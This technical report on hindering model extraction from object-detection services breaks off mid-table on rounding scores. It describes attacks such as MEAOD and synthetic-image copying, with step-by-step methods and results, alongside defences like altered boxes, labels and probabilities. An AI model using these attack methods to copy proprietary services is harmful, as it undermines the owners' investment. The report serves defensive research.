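# Altering an object detector's responses to hinder model extraction

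## What an object detector returns and how it is copied

An object detector is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and reports which objects are in it and where they are. Self-driving systems and industrial inspection rely on detectors, and several cloud companies sell detection as an online service. The customer uploads an image and receives a list of objects, but never sees the network. Training a detector takes a large collection of labelled images and many hours of computing. A customer can avoid much of that work by collecting the service's answers and training another network on them, which is called model extraction. In this report, the target detector is the detector behind the service, the copier is the customer who collects the answers, and the copy is the network that the copier trains. Research papers usually call these the "victim", "attacker" and "substitute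 model".

One countermeasure is for the service to alter its responses. It can shift a box, swap a label, drop an object or make a score less precise, hoping that the copy will learn the errors while honest customers hardly notice them. Few researchers have tested such alterations on detectors, and much of the evidence is indirect, coming from studies of detectors trained on faulty annotations. An alteration's effectiveness depends on what a response contains and how the copier uses it.

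### Detections, thresholds and duplicate boxes

A response is everything the service returns for one image. It is a list, and each entry in the list is a detection: a class label, a bounding box (an upright rectangle around the object) and usually a confidence score. Google Cloud's *Detect multiple objects*, the documentation for object detection in the company's Vision service, prints the response to a photograph of a bicycle. Rounded to three decimals, it reads:

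| Label | Score | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 0.896 | 0.321 | 0.789 | 0.438 | 0.973 |
| Bicycle | 0.887 | 0.312 | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.971 |
| Bicycle wheel | 0.635 | 0.513 | 0.761 | 0.626 | 0.946 |
| Picture frame | 0.621 | 0.792 | 0.162 | 0.970 | 0.313 |
| Tire | 0.559 | 0.321 | 0.789 | 0.438 | 0.973 |
| Door | 0.516 | 0.776 | 0.371 | 0.941 | 0.815 |

The positions are fractions of the image's width and height. For each box, the service returns all four corners and a code that links the label to Google's database of concepts. The list is sorted from highest score to lowest, according to Google Cloud's reference pages, and has at most ten results unless the customer requests a different number. It can also be empty, and the documentation's sample code handles that case.

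A confidence threshold is the minimum score a detection needs to be kept. With a threshold of 0.6, the tire and the door would drop out of the list above. The service may apply a threshold before it replies, and the customer may apply a stricter one afterwards. In Amazon's competing service, Rekognition, the caller sets the threshold. AWS's *DetectLabels* gives a default of 55% and an allowed range of 0 to 100. Rekognition reports one confidence value for the label and another for each box with that label.

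A typical network scores many candidate boxes, including a cluster around each clearly visible object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates before the detector returns its list. It keeps the highest-scoring candidate, deletes every other candidate that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring candidate left. Many detectors run this separately for each class, which would explain why the wheel and the tire in Google's example both survive although their boxes are identical.

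### Measuring overlap and accuracy

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If a bicycle fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 6,400 pixels, the total area grows to 13,600, and the IoU drops to 0.47.

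Mean average precision (mAP) combines these overlaps into one score for a detector. Suppose a test set contains three bicycles, and the detector returns one box for each, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and IoUs of 0.67, 0.47 and 0.90. The common variant mAP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so only the second box is wrong. We go through the boxes from highest to lowest score and, after each one, compute precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real bicycles found so far). Precision is 1, 1/2, then 2/3, and recall is 1/3, 1/3, then 2/3. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

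Small changes can affect this measure considerably. If the misplaced box had been off by 18 pixels each way instead of 20, its IoU would have been 0.51 and the average precision would have been 1. A stricter variant, mAP50:95, averages the result over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, so it gives higher values when boxes fit tightly. At a limit of 0.75, only the box with score 0.6 still counts, and the average precision drops to 0.11. The scores affect the calculation only by setting the order of the detections.

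### The extraction procedure

Most of this research assumes a copier with black-box access, who can send images and read responses but cannot see the network's weights or internal values. The copier does not have the images on which the owner trained the target, but can gather related ones, such as street scenes or household photographs, from public datasets and the web. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, make these assumptions and add that the copier knows which classes the target can detect, from its documentation or by trial. They also require that the copy cost less to train than the original did and that the number of queries stay low enough to escape the owner's notice.

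The copier first collects images without labels, because the target will supply the labels. The copier then submits the images and stores each response. After discarding detections with low scores, the copier treats the rest as ground truth, the answers that training takes to be correct. For instance, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *SODM*, saved the responses in the annotation format of Pascal VOC, a public dataset of everyday photographs, as if human annotators had drawn the boxes.

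The copier then trains the copy in the ordinary way, adjusting its parameters to minimise the average of a loss L(F_V(x), F_S(x)) over the query images x, where F_V(x) is the target's response and F_S(x) is the copy's output. L is the loss that belongs to the chosen detector design, and it generally penalises wrong classes, badly placed boxes, and confidence where the labels show no object. Li and colleagues argue that the copier has little choice of loss. Someone copying a classifier can design a loss that pulls the copy's whole output towards the target's, but a detector returns only the list that remains after non-maximum suppression, not its raw output.

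The copy's training therefore depends heavily on the quality of the responses. If a response omits a car, the training data label that patch of the image as background, and the loss penalises the copy for finding the car. Li and colleagues report that training is very sensitive to missing objects and to background labelled as an object, and their attack includes a step that repairs such faults. Detectors make these mistakes even when a service returns their output unaltered, and a service that alters its responses adds more on purpose.

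### How detector output differs from classifier output

Most work on model extraction concerns image classifiers, which assign a single label to a whole image, and most published defences were designed for them. Object detectors differ from classifiers in three ways that limit how far those results apply.

A classifier's output has a fixed shape, but a detector returns a list of varying length, with perhaps six detections for one photograph and none for the next. This gives the service more to alter, because it can remove, invent or move detections as well as relabel them. It also gives the copier more data per query, since a single crowded street scene yields dozens of labelled objects.

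For each object it finds, a detector returns a label such as "van" with one score or none, whereas many classifiers return a probability for every class they know. From a classifier's answer of 60% van, 35% truck and 5% car, the copier can see how close the alternatives came. Zhang and colleagues describe detectors as returning only locations and bare labels, and consider this a reason why copying one takes so many queries. Commercial services return a little more. Google and Amazon both provide scores, Google's example gives two names for the same wheel, and Amazon adds parent categories such as "vehicle" for a car. Even so, defences that subtly alter a probability vector have almost nothing to alter in a detector's response.

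Object detectors typically return nothing for images far from their training data, according to Li and colleagues, who attribute this to processing steps such as non-maximum suppression. But suppression deletes a box only when a higher-scoring one overlaps it, so it cannot empty a list by itself. Low scores and the confidence threshold are the more likely cause. Either way, the copier pays for a query and learns at most that the image contains no known object. A classifier, by contrast, has to spread its probabilities over its classes whatever the image shows, so even a meaningless image produces an answer a copy can learn from. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) cites Copycat CNN, an attack on classifiers that succeeded with random data.

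Methods built for classifiers can therefore do badly on detectors. Zhang and colleagues tried Knockoff Nets, a well-known attack on classifiers, against a detector. After 35,780 queries the copy had 27% of the target's mAP50.

### The MEAOD attack

Li and colleagues designed MEAOD to use a limited number of queries on the images most useful for training the copy. The copier starts with a pool of related, unlabelled images and a rough copy. The copier runs the copy on every image in the pool, which uses no queries, and sends the target only the images with the least certain predictions. After each round, the copier trains the copy on the target's new responses and selects images again.

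Uncertainty has two parts, one for the class and one for the position. For each object, the class part is C × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))², where C is the copy's confidence that there is an object at all and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it assigns to the two most likely classes. With C at 0.8, an object with probabilities of 50% for van and 40% for truck scores 0.65, while one with 90% for van and 5% for truck scores 0.02. The position part sums 1 − IoU between the copy's highest-confidence box for the object and each other box proposed for it, so scattered boxes give a high value. MEAOD multiplies the two parts and sums the products over all objects in the image.

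A second stage deals with rare classes. A copier's street scenes may contain thousands of pedestrians but hardly any traffic cones, in which case the copy will be poor at detecting cones. MEAOD counts the labels received so far, searches the web for images of the scarce classes, and ranks the results by a score that favours large images with at least some objects that the copy recognises clearly.

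Li and colleagues tested the attack with 10,000 queries, three fifths of them in the first stage. They trained targets on COCO, a large general-purpose dataset from which they used 20 classes, and on nuImages, a set of driving scenes. The copier's pool came from other public datasets, Pascal VOC and the driving collection BDD100K. When target and copy both used the YOLOv5 design, the copy reached 71.3% of the target's mAP50 on COCO (0.457 against 0.641) and 80.5% on nuImages (0.579 against 0.719). The results for all pairs of designs, as a share of the target's mAP50, were:

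| Target | Copy | COCO | nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 67.9% | 75.5% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 64.9% | 74.4% |
| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 80.7% | 85.0% |

Keeping the target's design secret evidently does little to protect it. On nuImages, a YOLOv5 copy of the YOLOv7 target did better than a YOLOv7 copy. The high percentages for Fast R-CNN, an older design, need careful interpretation because that target was the weakest of the four. Its copy on COCO had an mAP50 of 0.447, slightly below the 0.457 of the YOLOv5 copy of YOLOv5, and its percentage is higher only because the target's own score was lower.

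Careful image selection also made only a modest difference. With 10,000 images picked at random from the same pool, the YOLOv5 copy reached 62.2% of its target on COCO and 70.2% on nuImages. Selecting images by uncertainty raised this to 66.8% and 73.6%. Adding the web images raised nuImages to 79.8% but did not change the COCO result, perhaps because the copier's pool for COCO already covered all 20 classes. A defence that only disrupted image selection would therefore leave the copier with most of the benefit.

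As Li and colleagues raised the query budget in steps to 25,000, the copy's performance rose and then levelled off near 86% of the target's. The larger budgets also used up more of the copier's pool, so the pool may have limited performance as much as the target did. Training the YOLOv5 copy for nuImages took about 28 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 81 hours for the original.

### Attacks with synthetic images

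MEAOD needs real, related photographs, which are easy to find for traffic but harder to find for a confidential manufacturing process. Other attacks need few real photographs or none. Imitated Detectors, by Liang and colleagues (2022), starts from a few real samples and uses a text-to-image model to generate more objects for the query images. *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection*, by Shah and colleagues (2023), uses no real images. It trains a generator to produce the queries, a technique that earlier work had used on classifiers, and extends the technique to box coordinates. SODM, by Zhang and colleagues, uses ChatGPT to write prompts and the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn them into pictures. With 8,993 queries, the copy reached 93% of the target's mAP50.

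In the same comparison, Imitated Detectors reached 80% with 12,000 queries. These percentages are not directly comparable with MEAOD's because the target was different and was trained on only 5,717 images, fewer than the copier sent as queries. The 93% also somewhat overstates how well the copy matched the target. On the stricter mAP50:95, the copy had 80% of the target's score (0.429 against 0.537), so it found objects almost as well as the target but drew the boxes less accurately.

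More recent evidence for this comes from OD-Copycat, an attack that Leao (2026) presents in a dissertation at the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Brazil. It generates images with diffusion models and uses the target's responses to guide which images it generates and keeps. The copy recovered over 83% of the target's performance without any real images, and the method needs only labels, not confidence scores. Returning nothing on unfamiliar images therefore hinders copying less than it did in 2023, because a copier who knows the class names can now generate familiar images on demand.

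## Measuring what an alteration costs the user and the copier

Before a service alters its responses, it should measure the effect on both users and copiers, because an alteration can make the responses much less useful to honest users while barely hindering a copier. Experiments on faulty training labels suggest that this is the usual outcome.

### Costs to the user

mAP alone is a poor measure of what users lose. It summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, whereas a user works with one threshold and needs boxes of a certain tightness. An IoU of 0.5 may be enough to count people in a shop, while a robot arm that picks up parts may need 0.9. The service should find out which confidence thresholds its users set and what IoU they need, then compute precision and recall at those values, with and without the alteration.

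Counts need a separate check. Suppose a car park holds 200 cars and the service hides each one with 5% probability. The user then counts 190 on average, and averaging over a year of photographs does not correct the error. If the service also invents ten cars per image, the average count is right again, but each list omits about ten real cars and includes ten that do not exist. That is acceptable to a user who only needs the count, but not to one who uses the list to send drivers to empty spaces.

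The service should also measure the largest single error, because one large error barely changes the average. Suppose the service moves each edge of a box by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5% of the object's width or height. Most edges will barely move, but of the four million edges in a million boxes, about two will move by more than a quarter of the object's width or height. A fixed limit on the displacement would prevent this.

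### Costs to the copier

To measure the copier's loss, the service should train three models on the same images, with the same design and training schedule. The first is trained on true labels, the second on unaltered responses and the third on altered responses. Suppose their mAP50 on a common test set is 0.60, 0.50 and 0.47. The gap of 0.10 between the first and second comes from the target detector's mistakes, and the gap of 0.03 between the second and third comes from the alteration. A service that compared the third model only with the first would wrongly attribute the whole gap of 0.13 to the alteration.

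Two copies trained on identical data can differ slightly by chance, so the service should repeat each training run with different random starting values. It should also vary the number of queries, because a copier can overcome some alterations by collecting more data.

The test images need true labels rather than the target's responses. Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, ran an existing detector over driving footage and trained a new one on its output, much as a copier would. The new detector had an average precision of 0.528 on test images with automatic labels, but only 0.302 on a hand-labelled subset. Part of the gap arose because the hand-labelled images included many very small objects. But testing against automatic labels also raises a copy's score when it repeats the original detector's mistakes.

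The copy's confidence scores matter too. Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Noise Annotation*, observed that noisy labels tend to lower a detector's scores, and that mAP, which depends only on their order, may not fully reflect this. A copy trained on altered responses may therefore find fewer objects at a fixed threshold than its mAP suggests, although the copier can compensate by lowering the threshold.

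### Random and systematic errors

A user relies on each response individually, so any error in it has its full effect. But a copier trains a model on thousands of responses, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) explain the principle with the example of estimating a room's temperature from unreliable measurements y by finding the number z with the smallest average loss. For the squared loss (z − y)², the slope of the average loss is 2(z − mean of y), which is zero when z is the mean. For the absolute loss |z − y|, the slope is the share of measurements below z minus the share above it, which is zero at the median. Training a neural network in effect solves this problem separately for each input. If the errors in the training targets average zero, a network trained with squared loss on unlimited data learns exactly what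 it would have learned from clean targets. With limited data, the variance of the remaining error is the average variance of the noise divided by the number of training samples. When Lehtinen and colleagues trained networks to clean up grainy images, noisy targets gave almost the same quality as clean ones (31.61 against 31.63 decibels).

Suppose a service moves the left edge of every car by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The edge a user receives is off by 4 pixels on average. If the copy in effect averages over 100 similar cars, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, and with 400 cars it falls to 0.25. Zero-mean jitter therefore mainly forces the copier to collect more data. If the service instead moves every left edge 5 pixels to the left, the copy learns to place left edges 5 pixels too far left, however many queries the copier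 makes, but every user receives boxes with the same error.

The mean and the median are equal when errors are symmetric, and *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) gives a similar symmetry condition for squared and absolute loss to agree in image denoising. When errors are asymmetric, the copier's choice of loss matters. If the service leaves an edge alone in 80% of responses and moves it outwards by 10 pixels in the other 20%, the mean position is off by 2 pixels but the median is correct. A copier who uses absolute loss could therefore learn the correct edge, even though one response in five has a box 10 pixels too wide. Lehtinen and colleagues found that absolute loss worked well on images until random colours had replaced about half the pixels.

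The same is true of class labels. If the service swaps 20% of labels at random, the correct class is still by far the most common label for each kind of object, so the copy can learn it. But if the service calls every van a truck, the copy will too, and so will every user's software. Errors from randomly hiding objects do not average out to zero, because no opposite error cancels an omission. Still, if a service hides 20% of cars at random, the copy should rank cars well above background, only with less confidence, which fits the lower scores that Ryoo and colleagues observed.

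Both kinds of error affect users in full, whereas only systematic errors do so for the copier. An alteration helps the service only if it damages something the copier needs and users do not, or if it reaches copiers more often than users.

### Where the rule is only approximate for detectors

Many detectors use neither squared nor absolute loss for their boxes. *Narrowing the Gap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) lists several losses based on IoU, and the box that minimises such a loss need not have edges at the mean or the median. Training also begins by assigning many candidate positions, called anchors, to either a labelled object or the background. A shifted box can change these assignments, so an error in position can also mislabel which parts of the image contain an object. Finally, errors stop averaging to zero when values reach a limit, as Lehtinen and colleagues point out for overexposed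 pixels. The same can happen at the border of a photograph, where a box cannot move outwards.

Wang and colleagues measured how well averaging works. They added normally distributed noise to every box edge in COCO's 118,000 training images. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% or 10% of the object's width or height. They then trained detectors on the noisy boxes and tested them on clean labels.

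| Detector | Noise | mAP50:95 | mAP50 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | none | 0.385 | 0.573 | 0.416 |
| FCOS | 5% | 0.371 | 0.569 | 0.403 |
| FCOS | 10% | 0.335 | 0.549 | 0.360 |
| Faster R-CNN | none | 0.375 | 0.582 | 0.409 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 0.358 | 0.578 | 0.390 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10% | 0.333 | 0.563 | 0.356 |

Zero-mean noise harms detectors mainly on metrics that require tight boxes. At 10% noise, FCOS lost 13% of its mAP50:95 but only 4% of its mAP50. Throughout training, predictions fitted the clean boxes better than the noisy ones, so the detectors were evidently not memorising the noise.

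The same noise would harm users far more than it would harm the copier. If each edge of a perfectly fitting box moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10%, the box's average IoU with the object drops to about 0.73, and roughly half of such boxes fall below 0.75. A user who needs an IoU of 0.75 would therefore lose about half of the detections, whereas the mAP of both detectors at that threshold fell by only 13%. At a threshold of 0.5, both the user and the copier would lose almost nothing.

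Few experiments compare random with systematic box errors directly. In *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients*, Sanner, Grauhan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to find bleeding in three-dimensional head scans, using training boxes that were all too small, all too large or randomly off-centre. Each set overlapped the correct boxes by about 80% on average. On 18 scans from a separate group of patients, average precision at an IoU of 0.3 fell from 0.514 to 0.463 with small boxes, 0.464 with large ones and 0.500 with off-centre ones. On 30 scans from the same source as the training data, it fell from 0.728 to 0.706 with small boxes, 0.682 with large ones and 0.710 with off-centre ones. The random errors did the least harm in both tests, which fits the rule, but with so few scans, differences of this size could easily be chance.

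*FMG-Det* (2025) remarks, to the contrary, that random box noise is harder for a model to learn from than consistent human errors. The disagreement may be due to the test labels. If annotators always draw boxes slightly too large in both the training and test sets, a model that learns this habit scores well, but the habit would count as an error against accurate boxes.

### Wrong classes, misplaced boxes, missing boxes and invented boxes

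The best available figures for the four basic kinds of alteration come from two studies of annotation noise. Neither involved a service or a copier, so this evidence is indirect.

Chadwick and Newman trained a small detector from scratch for each kind of noise, using 5,985 images from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. They measured each detector's average precision for cars in 1,122 other images. They applied each kind of noise with a probability of 0.25 or 0.5. For wrong classes, this was the chance of replacing every label in an image with the next class on the list. For misplaced or missing boxes, it was the chance of shifting and rescaling a given box or of deleting it. For invented boxes, it was the chance of adding one random box to an image. The combined setting applied all three kinds of box noise and left the classes of real objects unchanged.

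| Noise | Probability 0.25 | Probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| Wrong classes | 0.506 | 0.385 |
| Misplaced boxes | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| Missing boxes | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Invented boxes | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Combined box noise | 0.457 | 0.317 |

The detector lost only 18% of its average precision when half of all boxes were missing, but if a service hid the boxes for half of all cars, its users would miss those cars.

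Wrong classes did the most damage, partly because of how the test was designed. Chadwick and Newman always substituted the same wrong class, so the errors were systematic, and at a probability of 0.5 the wrong label was about as common as the right one. Invented boxes seem to do little damage partly because each image received at most one, however many real objects it contained. The score also rose when the number of invented boxes doubled, which is probably not a real effect and suggests that chance can shift these results by about 0.03.

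Ryoo and colleagues tested lower noise levels on COCO using Faster R-CNN. They replaced classes with random other classes, displaced boxes by a milder method than earlier studies, removed boxes and added invented ones. They then applied all four at once, each at the stated level. The values are mAP50:95, and the detector scored 0.374 on clean labels.

| Noise | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
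| Wrong classes | 0.365 | 0.360 | 0.357 | 0.350 |
| Misplaced boxes | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.357 | 0.354 |
| Missing boxes | 0.371 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.361 |
| Invented boxes | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.366 | 0.365 |
| All four | 0.357 | 0.331 | 0.299 | 0.266 |

At an alteration rate of 20%, wrong classes lowered the detector's score by 6%, misplaced boxes by 5%, missing boxes by 3% and invented boxes by 2%. Users would again lose more, since one label in five would be wrong or one object in five missing.

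Combining the four kinds of noise had a much larger effect. At 5%, the combined loss of 0.017 was about the sum of the separate losses, but at 20% it was 0.108, compared with a sum of 0.066. Ryoo and colleagues conclude that the kinds of noise reinforce each other at higher levels. With all four combined, the detector also confused background with objects much more often. But this is hardly a usable defence, because if the errors fall independently, a combined level of 20% means that nearly half of all real objects are missing, misplaced or in the wrong class, before counting the invented ones.

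The copier's choice of detector matters as much as the noise. Ryoo and colleagues repeated the combined test with other designs:

| Detector | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.162 | 0.010 |
| RetinaNet | 0.365 | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.171 | 0.018 |
| FCOS | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.297 | 0.234 | 0.090 |
| ATSS | 0.394 | 0.361 | 0.324 | 0.262 | 0.118 |
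| DINO | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.365 | 0.297 | 0.155 |

With 20% combined noise, DINO, the newest design in the table, did almost as well as Faster R-CNN with clean labels. A service that tests its defence on an old detector will therefore overestimate the protection. The gap between designs was still wide at 30%, and the designs did not all do badly until the noise reached 40%.

Wrong classes were the most harmful kind of noise in both studies, and *Annotation Quality Versus Quantity for Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* (2024) reports the same. The order of the others is less certain. The 2024 study found missing boxes more harmful than misplaced ones, whereas Ryoo and colleagues, like Chadwick and Newman, found the reverse. *FMG-Det*, however, cites earlier work in which box noise did much more damage than class noise. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the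 size of the errors. A box is either missing or not, but a misplaced box can be off by two pixels or by half its width, so the harm depends on how large an error the researchers choose.

### How a deliberate defence differs from annotation noise

These results carry over to altered responses only roughly, for several reasons:

- Since errors can reinforce each other, an alteration may do more harm on top of the target detector's own mistakes than it would to clean labels.
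- A copier often has fewer images. MEAOD's 10,000 queries, for example, are less than a tenth of the COCO training set, so random errors have less opportunity to cancel.
- A service can choose its errors, whereas the two studies scattered theirs at random. It can concentrate them on the objects that would teach a copy most, or repeat the same error whenever the same image arrives, so that the copier gains nothing by asking again.
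- Real annotators do not err at random either. According to *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), they mostly shift boxes horizontally or vertically, and large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) notes that people usually miss objects because of clutter or occlusion. A copier who expects such errors may be badly prepared for a deliberate defence, and a service that imitates them may be harder to notice.
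- A service with paying customers cannot make a quarter of its labels wrong. At 5%, which is more realistic, no single kind of noise cost Ryoo and colleagues' detector more than 0.009.
- A copier can repair the labels or train in a way that tolerates errors. When Chadwick and Newman had two networks screen out each other's suspicious labels, average precision under the heavier combined noise rose from 0.317 to 0.605, close to the 0.629 for clean labels.

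A copier can also mix altered responses with a small set of accurate labels. *Annotation Quality Versus Quantity for Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* found that adding data with worse annotations still helps, though less so as annotation quality falls.

### Label errors in the benchmarks

The "true" labels in these tests contain errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated four well-known datasets. Crowdworkers marked every possible object and drew boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each one. The number of objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO's validation images and 60% in KITTI. The last two figures overstate the mistakes of the original annotators, who had deliberately left some regions unlabelled or marked crowds as a single group. But missing objects that were at least 40 pixels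 tall and had a clear class still amounted to 7.3% of COCO's original labels and 2.4% of KITTI's. Misplaced boxes were also common, but wrong classes were rare.

The label corrections changed detectors' scores considerably. The mAP50:95 of one YOLOv8 model fell from 0.517 to 0.478 on COCO and from 0.747 to 0.267 on KITTI, but rose from 0.381 to 0.444 on Cityscapes. The ranking of the six detectors stayed largely the same, except on KITTI, where Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first. Detectors that, like Grounding DINO, can search for any object named in words scored higher on the new KITTI labels, while the models tuned to KITTI scored much lower.

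A change of 0.04 on COCO is several times larger than the effect of any single kind of noise at 5%. A service can therefore trust a comparison of two copies on the same test labels more than the absolute score of either. Missing labels can also hide harm to users. If the distant pedestrians in a test set are unlabelled, the test will show no loss when a service stops reporting them, and measured precision may improve. Before testing an alteration that hides or adds objects, the service should have people check a sample of its test images for unlabelled objects.

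### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make measuring accuracy a legal duty for some detectors. It requires providers of high-risk systems to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). These systems must also perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers also urge providers to avoid misleading statements about a system's performance (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

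These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many detection services will never be high-risk. For example, the amending regulation's preamble excludes systems that only check the quality of goods, without a safety purpose, from the definition of a safety component.

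Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have protection, where appropriate, against "confidentiality attacks", which arguably include model extraction, so a provider could cite it in support of a defence. It does not mention deliberate alterations. But customers receive the altered responses, so a provider that declared the accuracy of the unaltered ones would overstate the accuracy customers get. The safest reading is that the declared figures should come from tests with the alteration switched on. If the service alters some customers' responses more than others', a single average could mislead those who receive the worst ones.

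## Altering, rounding or withholding confidence scores

A service can change a detector's confidence scores without changing its labels or boxes. The idea comes from research on classifiers, whose probabilities can help an attacker considerably in copying the model. A detector returns a single score per box, which leaves much less to alter, and attackers can largely do without that score.

### Altering a classifier's probabilities

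Copies trained on full probabilities, such as 60% van, 35% truck and 5% car, are often more accurate than copies trained on the label "van" alone. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) measured the difference by attacking four image classifiers in several ways. The best copy of a classifier with 256 classes was 83.0% accurate when the original returned all probabilities and 75.8% accurate when it returned only the top label. For a classifier of bird species, the figures were 71.3% and 53.3%.

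Several defences try to cause a similar loss while still returning probabilities. Prediction poisoning, an older method that Tang and colleagues tested, alters the probabilities so that each training step changes the copy's parameters in a direction that differs as much as possible from the one the unaltered probabilities would give. With this defence, an ordinary copier of the 256-class model reached only 66.2%. A copier who knew the defence got back to 82.8% by building a table of unaltered probabilities and their altered versions, looking up each response, and averaging the unaltered entries that matched it.

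ModelGuard, Tang and colleagues' own defence, keeps the total change to the probabilities below a set limit, leaves the top label the same, and returns valid probabilities that add up to 1. The stronger of its two versions stores a few typical sets of probabilities for each top label and returns the first stored set that is close enough to the true one. The copier therefore cannot tell which of many possible originals produced a given response. The best copy of the 256-class model reached 75.2%, about the same as when the copier saw only top labels.

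In *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, Wu, Fu and colleagues use a simpler operation, multiplying the probabilities by a fixed matrix that moves part of each class's probability to other classes. They first optimise the matrix against a simulated copier. In one test, the copier used images from CIFAR-100, a public set of small pictures, to copy a classifier for the ten classes of a related set, CIFAR-10. The defence cut the copy's accuracy from 85.2% to 61.8%. When the copier's images were more like the classifier's training data, the copy's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 84.1%. In both cases the defended classifier lost one percentage point of accuracy, because the matrix sometimes changes the top label.

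### How ADS-C keeps the top label

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, adapt antidistillation sampling, a defence designed for language models, to classifiers. The service trains a small network as a stand-in for the copy and measures how much its predictions disagree with the target's on a set of images. It then makes two versions of the stand-in, one with its parameters moved slightly in the direction that increases the disagreement and one with them moved slightly the other way. For each image a customer sends, the service runs both versions and computes a value for every class y:

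Δ(y) = (log p₊(y) − log p₋(y)) / 2ε

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities from the two versions, and ε is the size of the parameter change. A positive Δ(y) means a copy would probably get worse if it learned to give class y more probability. The service multiplies each original probability p(y) by e^(λΔ(y)), where λ is the strength of the defence, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

With a large λ, another class could overtake the top class t. The service therefore limits λ separately for each image. For every class j with a higher Δ than the top class, the largest safe strength is

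(log p(t) − log p(j) − m) / (Δ(j) − Δ(t))

where m is a small safety margin, 0.05 in the experiments. The service uses the smallest of these limits, or the strength it originally wanted if that is lower. If a limit is negative, because the two classes were almost tied from the start, it leaves the response unaltered.

Suppose Δ is 0 for van, 1 for truck and 6 for car in the example above, and the intended strength is 1. The limit is 0.49 for truck and 0.41 for car, so the service uses the lower limit, 0.41. The response becomes 35% van, 31% truck and 34% car. The top label is still "van", but the copier now learns that the vehicle looks more like a car than a truck. At a strength of 1, "car" would have received 93%.

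At the highest strength tested, the copy's accuracy fell from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, and every top label stayed the same. Ullah and Khojasteh write that no earlier defence of this kind guarantees an unchanged top label for every query, but ModelGuard imposes the same constraint.

The guarantee also lets a copier avoid the altered probabilities by training on the top labels alone. Copies trained this way reached 47.0% and 81.6%, almost the same as with unaltered probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh explain that their classifiers were so confident that the other probabilities contained little information. Tang and colleagues' copiers gained more from probabilities, perhaps because they used images from other datasets, on which a classifier tends to be less certain.

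### Why one score per box leaves little to alter

When a detector returns only "van, 0.60", these defences have no truck or car score to move probability to. A transition matrix for a single score would be a single number, which must be 1 because each row adds up to 1, so the score would not change. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (Koda and Morikawa, 2025) also notes that defences for classifiers are not straightforward to extend to detectors.

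The service could treat a score of 0.60 for a van as a 60% probability of a van and a 40% probability of no van, then alter the score as long as "van" remained the more likely answer. For a classifier, this rule keeps the top label the same, so it doesn't affect users who read only that label. But users of a detector set their own thresholds. Lowering a score from 0.90 to 0.51 satisfies the rule but hides the van from anyone with a threshold of 0.6.

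The score also matters less in training, because the usual detector losses need only labels and boxes. In MEAOD, Li and colleagues use the target's scores to discard low-confidence detections, with a separate threshold for each class that rises with the number of detections in that class. They select new images by the copy's uncertainty, so altered scores would not directly affect this choice. Against this kind of attack, changing a score matters only if it moves a detection across the threshold.

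### Rounding

Rounding is the mildest alteration. For the bicycle photograph in Google's documentation, it would give:

| Label | Original score | Rounded to nearest tenth | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 0.896 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bicycle | 0.887 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bicycle wheel | 0.635 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
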